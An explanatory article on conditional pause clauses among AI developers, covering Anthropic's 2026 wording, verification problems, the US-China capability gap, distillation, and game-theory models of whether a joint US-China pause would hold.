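# Including Chinese AI companies in a joint pause: verification and cooperation between the United States and China

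## What is a conditional pause clause, and what does it ask of other companies?

A conditional pause clause is a statement by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that it would slow or stop work on more capable systems if other developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the most prominent example on 4 June 2026. The pause would be temporary and apply only to new systems, so people could keep using existing ones. The idea appeals to companies that think AI is advancing faster than the work on its safety but fear that a rival would take the lead if they stopped alone. Those rivals include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance, which all build large models some months behind the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so whether the condition is met depends partly on them.

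Building such a model takes compute (computing capacity), which is measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, and most are AI chips, or accelerators, designed for the calculations that AI needs. They are used for both training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer can keep its weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them so that anyone can run or modify it. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and the strongest now come from China. A developer that is behind can also use distillation, which is training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

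### The wording of June 2026

The clause comes near the end of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the article presents evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase. In one experiment, two human researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed roughly 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, although humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Favaro and Clark say this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human involvement. They say that this has not happened and may never happen, but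 they worry that if it does, small flaws in a model's behaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

Anthropic argues that more time would help unless the least cautious developers use it to catch up. It therefore wants systems that would let developers check that others around the world have really slowed or stopped, and that nobody is using the slowdown to advance in secret. Once such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner".

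Anthropic endorsed having the option to pause, but news coverage made its position sound firmer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Scientific American was closer when it wrote that companies at the frontier should be ready to slow down.

"We expect that we would" is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, so the company would break no promise if it acted differently. Anthropic attached no date or penalty to the forecast. It also depends on two conditions, the existence of verification systems and the conduct of other companies. The systems do not exist yet, although Anthropic said that its in-house institute would help to build them, so no rival could activate the clause today by stopping.

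The phrase "slow down or temporarily pause" covers two different actions. A pause is fairly easy to define as no new training above an agreed line, but a slowdown needs an agreed rate and a way to measure it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made clear that he means a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A reader who takes the June clause as an offer to stop may therefore expect more than Anthropic would give, because a coordinated slowdown would also satisfy its wording.

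Which companies count as "at or near the frontier" is hard to settle. Anthropic's clause names no company or country and sets no threshold. One definition, from earlier academic work, covers models that come close to the average capability of the most capable existing ones and also differ from other models in scale, design or abilities. But that average depends on how many models are included. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If both figures hold, a rough calculation suggests that a Chinese model would manage tasks about a third as long as the American leader's,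 which could be called either near the frontier or far from it.

The group of companies whose restraint the leaders need would also grow during a pause. While the leaders stood still, companies that started too far behind to matter would get closer through their own research and through distillation. The clause has no provision for this, and Anthropic did not say whether it needs every such developer to pause or only most of them. Elsewhere in the article, Favaro and Clark write that a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs" in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, which leaves open what happens if one refuses.

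"Verifiable" is the hardest condition in the sentence to meet. Favaro and Clark treat "detectable" as a lower standard, and they think even that is unusually hard to reach for AI. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and electricity they use have many ordinary uses, and the reward for cheating is very large, because whoever carries on while others wait could end up in front. They do not think the task is impossible, and they cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and let each other inspect the result. But they add that such regimes took decades to build, and that there won't be decades to build one for AI.

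What inspectors would have to look for depends on what the companies have agreed to stop, which the clause describes only as "frontier AI development". If that means training, inspectors could in principle search for large training runs. But if AI agents are doing the research, part of the development consists of running finished models (inference), so a data centre with no large training run could still be full of agents working on the next model.

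Favaro and Clark point out some of the gaps themselves. They write that nobody would believe in a pause without agreed rules for starting it, ending it and settling disputes, but they supply none of the three. Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all stopped next spring, and by autumn one of them believed that its safety work had caught up while another disagreed. The clause as written includes no test for when to resume and names nobody to decide, so each company could resume on its own judgement while claiming to have kept its word.

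If every leading developer adopted the same clause, all of them could honour it without ever pausing, because each would be waiting for the others. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches piece by a software engineer, cynically calls the June clause "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse. That prediction could prove wrong, but the clause does lack a step that would start the process. In China, a commentary from Fudan University also noted the "strict limitations" on the proposal and the company's view that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

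### Earlier versions

Alaga and Schuett had already worked on several of these gaps in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which proposed a pause triggered by a test result. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer pauses first. Other developers are then notified directly, through a public announcement or by a shared auditor, and they pause work on similar models. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the model meets set safety thresholds.

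This deals with the problem of who pauses first, because the company that finds the danger pauses without waiting for the others. The scheme is also much more specific about which activities stop than the June clause is. Alaga and Schuett list training and deploying the failed model and similar ones, providing access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. They note that access to a model cannot be restricted once its weights are public, so they would have participants keep the weights of frontier models private. That would be a large concession for Chinese developers who have built their reputations on open weights.

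Alaga and Schuett leave it to others to decide how dangerous a result must be, and how similar two models must be before a failure in one halts work on the other. They describe four forms of the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. In the voluntary form, compliance depends on goodwill, perhaps helped by whistleblowers or by an outside body with the power to read documents and interview staff. They also warn that competitors who agree to stop work together may break antitrust law. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the survey did not cover whether a laboratory should pause because a competitor had.

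In September 2025 hunger strikers outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Asked a similar question in a 2026 interview, Hassabis said he would back a pause if every company and every country joined. His condition is stricter than Anthropic's about who must join, since Anthropic's requires only those near the frontier. It is looser about verification, because it doesn't specify how anyone would know whether the others had joined.

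### Clauses that work the other way

A company can also use its rivals' conduct as a reason to loosen its own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks, has since April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that it was not adding meaningfully to the overall danger. Even so, the provision lets one company's carelessness justify weaker safeguards at another. It also needs no inspection regime, because releases are public. Restraint is much harder to observe, so a company that had both this kind of clause and a conditional pause clause would find this one far easier to use.

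Anthropic's own policy became more conditional in the same period. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it committed to pause training whenever a model's capabilities exceeded the safeguards it had ready, whatever other companies were doing. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. The June clause came four months later, so it looks more like the conditional remainder of an older, unconditional commitment than a new offer of restraint. Part of the older promise survives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) says that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise applies even if no rival stops first, but Anthropic is the only judge of whether its condition has been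 met.

### The July 2026 statement

People often mention *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) alongside the Anthropic clause, but it is a different kind of document. It is a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, published in July, and signing it did not commit anyone to slow or stop anything. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Their reasoning is close to Anthropic's. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist. They asked only for the means to be developed, so someone could sign while believing that the world will never need to use them.

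The statement carries weight because its signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI also backed it as a company. In its official response, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace its advance. None of the twenty signatories whom the organisers list first works for a Chinese company. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the American developer Safe Superintelligence, wrote beside his signature that the plan "works only if it is done internationally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another American developer, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

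### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps without waiting for other companies. By the start of September 2026, it had made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) at the time that the changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Later that month, Amodei published his first pacing essay and promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

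Amodei announced larger steps on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks is "substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

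The second measure is aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei has said that this period may lengthen, and he recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days. The Reuters account in Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors.

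The delay holds up one training run at one company and doesn't bind that company's competitors. Anthropic also kept releasing products during this time. Tech Trenches notes that two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic had argued in June that stopping alone would mainly change who was in front.

Outsiders also have little way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance with the 14-day rule, which exempts safety and security work and lets Anthropic decide what qualifies. The one piece of evidence that does not rest wholly on goodwill is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement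 there would carry legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change. A Chinese developer deciding whether to hold back its own training run would want much stronger evidence than this.

The November essay also makes the June clause harder to interpret. Amodei writes in the essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Five months earlier, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause if others did. The two statements are consistent if Amodei is rejecting only a pause that leaves China out, which is how Mowshowitz reads the remark about authoritarian states in his commentary on the essay. They are also consistent if Anthropic would accept a joint slowdown but not a pause. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it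 can be built safely, would count against a complete halt even if every Chinese developer joined it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say outright whether a pause that included all the relevant parties would be desirable, and presumes he would say no.

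## Does a pause need Chinese developers, and how long could it last without them?

American companies could probably pause development for several months without Chinese developers joining and still be ahead when they resumed. A pause of several years would need Chinese participation. How long American companies could pause alone depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are and how much of their progress comes from following American ones, because they would lose that help during a pause.

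### How large is the gap?

The most familiar estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four months to 14. It was widest when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024.

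Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this probably understates the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to allow for this, but that figure is the writer's personal estimate.

Other measurements from 2026 are similar or slightly lower. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that in September Mozilla estimated the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months. The gap may have been growing again by November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s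 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison of six to seven months and suggested that nine was possible.

A single test can make Chinese models look stronger than broader tests do. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But four months later, Kimi K3's successor scored 47 on a broad index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

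These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. The second period is the one that matters for a pause, and it can be much longer.

### Compute and distillation

Chinese developers do better than their compute would predict. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, drawing on scarce evidence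 such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with IFP's figures, because a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and a fourfold increase is two, which would recover half of the 13 months.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. In an August 2026 report, IFP put the compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It took its figure for distillation, about seven months, from an American industry estimate. American AI companies have an interest in a high figure because they want the government to act against distillation.

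In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had about 7% of the capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures, and the supply and efficiency of chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI had recorded by August 2024 was about the same size as Horinger, which puts Horinger a little over two years behind the largest sites. Chinese developers also train on rented chips in other countries, so their models aren't necessarily two years behind.

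Distillation happens on a large scale. In written testimony to the Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that companies and universities now use distillation routinely, often to build smaller models.

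But message counts measure the effort put into distillation, and the benefit is much harder to measure. One small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, but a small model has much more to learn from a strong one than a near-frontier model does. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns that Anthropic reported had a very mixed impact. If these sceptics are right, Chinese developers would slow down less during an American pause than IFP's estimate implies.

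Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If IFP is right, the gap should widen in the coming months. But the US government restricted access to rented chips at about the same time, so the effect of the defences will be harder to isolate.

### Why a follower slows down when the leader stops

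Distillation is one of several ways a follower benefits from a leader. ChinaTalk calls the broader advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Chinese developers can read about promising techniques, steal secrets, or buy training data for much less than American companies paid a few months earlier. They also learn what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. As a follower approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

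Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this into a formula. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls all such transfers diffusion and assumes that each month they close a fixed share, d, of whatever gap remains. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, each month. If G is the gap after the leader stops, it shrinks at the rate

a + d × G

Diffusion is therefore fast at first and fades as G gets smaller, while the contribution from a stays the same. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

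G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(d × t) equals 1 + d × G₀/a. Write u for d × G₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/d) ln(1 + u)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower would need 12 months to catch up after a halt. Before the halt the follower was keeping pace with the leader, so at that speed it would cover the gap in six months, and G₀/(a + d × G₀) = 6. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u = 2, so u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the start of the halt, and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. After six months, 31% of the gap remains, and the follower needs another six months to close it because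 it is now moving at less than half its original speed.

The inputs are illustrative. Both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them as judgements for a worked example. Gan works backwards from them to the 80%, so the 80% is not a measurement of how much China depends on the United States. Running the formula forwards shows how much the answer depends on that share:

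| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | u | Months for which a six-month lead lasts after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 8.3 |
| About 80% | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 15.4 |

IFP's finding that distillation recovers half of the expected lead cannot be used directly in this table, because it is a share of the lead, not of monthly progress. The formula also holds the follower's own research constant. Gan's fuller model, in which compute and research speed can grow, gives a similar diffusion share, 81%, from the same two inputs.

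In Gan's model, a leader that slows down without stopping is never overtaken as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With the numbers above, that is only about a fifth of the leader's original speed. But at half speed, the lead would still shrink to about 37% of its original size, and if the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in less than seven months.

### The case for slowing down alone

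ChinaTalk's December 2026 article uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. It considers two policies separately, and their effects are quite different.

One approach is to limit the inputs to AI development, such as the compute that companies can use or the extent to which AI can automate their research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so a company can give up much of its compute and lose relatively little ground. On IFP's figures, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and cutting it to a quarter would shorten it by 6.5 months. American models would also improve more slowly, which would give Chinese developers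 less to learn from. The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate. If automation accelerates research as much as Anthropic expects, a Chinese developer that automated fully while American companies held back could close the gap much faster than past trends suggest.

The other policy is to let companies keep developing models but make them wait longer before release. Suppose that drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers, and that American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, so the true gap would stay about the same and might even widen. The gap between publicly available models could still narrow for a while. Delays only affect what Chinese developers learn from released models, not what they learn earlier through theft and gossip. ChinaTalk's author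 accepts that release delays aren't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. Delays would also do little about recursive self-improvement, which takes place before release.

Lighter regulation should reduce the US lead less than either. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

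Gan's simulations offer some support for the leading country pausing alone, but in them a joint pause can last longer. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or be overtaken, whereas a joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%. These figures come from a deliberately alarming scenario and assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

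Slowing the leader down at the wrong time can raise the global risk. Gan tested a rule that lets the leader advance only as fast as a monthly limit on risk allows. The rule makes the leader's own development safer, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous ones.

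### What could shorten the lead

China is unlikely to make enough AI chips within a year to substantially narrow the US lead in computing power. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

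American chips are the more immediate concern. According to 80,000 Hours, they will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, through legal purchases, smuggling and, above all, renting. The White House has said that Moonshot used cloud services to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Washington tightened the rules on such rentals in November, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. Looser rules could quickly speed up Chinese developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

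How long a pause could last without China depends partly on whether the United States enforces its own export rules. A pause could make enforcement harder, because if American companies trained fewer models, data centre owners would have spare capacity and would want to rent it out. Ordinary use of existing models might absorb most of that capacity, since Amazon says it cannot meet demand for computing power this year or next.

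Efficiency gains are harder to rule out. Chinese developers have found important ones, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. ChinaTalk doubts that such gains explain much of their progress. It cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch that companies with little compute have no particular reason to innovate faster than companies with a lot, which can run more experiments. Efficiency gains also spread back to American companies. But both points are weaker during a pause, when American companies would be running fewer experiments and could not use new techniques to build more capable models. In Gan's formula, faster Chinese innovation increases *a*, which makes the catch-up date earlier.

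Some Chinese executives think imitation has held back this kind of innovation. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reasoned that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead, according to a Chinese news report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If more companies follow ByteDance, Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, and a pause without China would have to be shorter.

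### How much of a lead is enough?

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Several American proposals aim to increase that lead before using any of it to slow down. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and IFP thinks the best case is more than two years.

It isn't clear that a larger US lead over China would persuade anyone to use it for a pause. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Whatever the benchmarks show, people can point to some other area in which China seems to be winning.

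People also disagree about what would happen if China briefly moved ahead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and, because it has greater research capacity, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If reaching that milestone first decides the contest, a short Chinese lead before then does little harm. But even a short lead might be decisive if a country could use a few months' advantage to cripple its rival's computer networks. Someone who believes that will want a much shorter pause without China, or none, and will care more about whether both sides would keep to a joint one.

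### What open weights do to a pause

Nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which affects a pause whether or not their developers join it. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. If American companies stopped today and Chinese companies kept publishing, anyone with enough hardware could eventually download a model as capable as the best American ones. Companies and governments that had never been near the frontier could then train it further. Other Chinese developers can also build on published models, even if American companies block distillation.

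Fewer people can run these weights than can download them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower on the index that Mozilla uses. Most individuals therefore can't run the strongest open models, but a well-funded company or a state can.

Nobody can recall published weights, so the timing of the last releases before a joint pause would matter a lot. A Chinese developer could publish its best model the day before the pause began without breaking the agreement, and every company outside the agreement could then build on that model.

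## When would both countries have reason to keep a joint pause?

Both countries would have reason to keep a joint pause if each expected to be better off complying than secretly continuing AI development. That depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be, how much it thinks the winner would gain, and whether inspectors could detect cheating in time for a response. Game theory models compare these considerations by assigning a number, called a payoff, to how much each side values each outcome. Nobody has measured the payoffs for AI, so the models cannot predict what the United States or China would do, but they can show which assumptions make a pause hold or collapse.

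Each country can pause or advance, which makes four outcomes. Gan, who derived the catch-up formula, also built a game about keeping an agreement. With the United States as the leader and China as the follower, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first in each cell:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

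Without inspections, these numbers create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If China advances, the United States gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. China faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Changing one payoff turns this into an assurance problem, also known as a stag hunt. Suppose advancing against a paused rival were worth only 2.0, because the country doing it feared losing control of its own AI. Each country would then pause if it were sure the other would, and advance if it expected the other to advance. Mutual pausing and mutual advancing would both be equilibria, meaning that neither country could do better by changing its choice alone. Since neither would want to cheat on a working pause,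 inspections would only have to convince each country that the other was complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they have to make cheating unprofitable.

### How dangerous does a race have to look?

Which of these games the countries are in depends mainly on how the shared danger compares with the prize. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked this out for the think tank RAND. Their two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country moves at a normal pace or speeds up by cutting back on safety, so the choice is closer to pacing than to a pause. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country speeds up, both bear a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. Countries moving at the same pace are equally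 likely to win, but if only one speeds up, the other's chance falls to x. Speeding up alone therefore brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and costs c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they have an assurance problem. With 10 for the winner, 4 for the loser and a 30% chance for the slower country, the gain is 1.2. A shared cost of 1 would leave both racing, while a shared cost of 2 would let them hold back together if they trusted each other.

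In either case, a country that expects its rival to speed up does best to speed up too, because both face the full danger once either one does. If two reckless developers are more dangerous than one, holding back would make sense more often. Abraham and colleagues leave that possibility for future work.

Rivals who expect to deal with each other indefinitely can often cooperate, since each can punish cheating later. A race to AGI gives them less chance to do this because it ends when someone wins. In a version of Abraham and colleagues' model where the countries choose again in each round, cooperation was easier if AGI was unlikely to arrive in any one round and if steady development brought large benefits in the meantime. Two governments that expected AGI within a year or two would have little time to punish cheating. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*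 (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, suggests that catastrophic risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, calculates how likely catastrophe must be to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) amounts to using it. A country that had paused would have nothing to retaliate with.

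Ash's worry still applies in an assurance problem, because each country must decide how sure it needs to be that the other will pause. The post treats losing as being as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is again nine times as bad. On those payoffs, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% should pause only if it is certain that its rival will too. At 15% it needs to be about 63% sure, and at 20% about 44%. The less worried government will therefore need stronger verification before it agrees to pause.

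### What changes when one country is ahead?

The LessWrong post and the RAND model both start with evenly matched countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for one country being ahead. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Their model has four parameters. The capability gap determines how likely the leader is to win if both sides behave alike. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence falls on both countries, and Roussel and colleagues measure it against the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 is a loss twice as large as that gain. Technological uncertainty covers whether and when anyone can build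 superintelligence, and the more there is, the less a lead or a burst of speed matters. A country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused.

Four outcomes follow, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. Their formulas give these ranges for the cost of losing control, if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low:

| World | Countries level | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
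|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Evenly matched countries would have an assurance problem across a wide range of assumptions about how bad losing control would be: each would pause if it were confident the other would too. When one country is far ahead, the laggard has more reason to race. It has a 12% chance of winning if both countries pause, but about 38% if it races while the leader pauses. That gain can be worth the extra risk, so the laggard will join a pause only if it thinks the harm from losing control is more than 3.6 times the value of winning. For evenly matched countries, the threshold is 1.6 times.

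Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, reads Amodei's first pacing essay in these terms. Amodei wants to slow down while using chip controls to widen the lead over China. Sinha replies that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it gets fewer chips. The formulas support this, since a wider gap increases the harm the laggard must expect from a catastrophe before it would agree to pause.

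Lowering the stakes would help more. If the two countries are equally matched, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has about the same effect.

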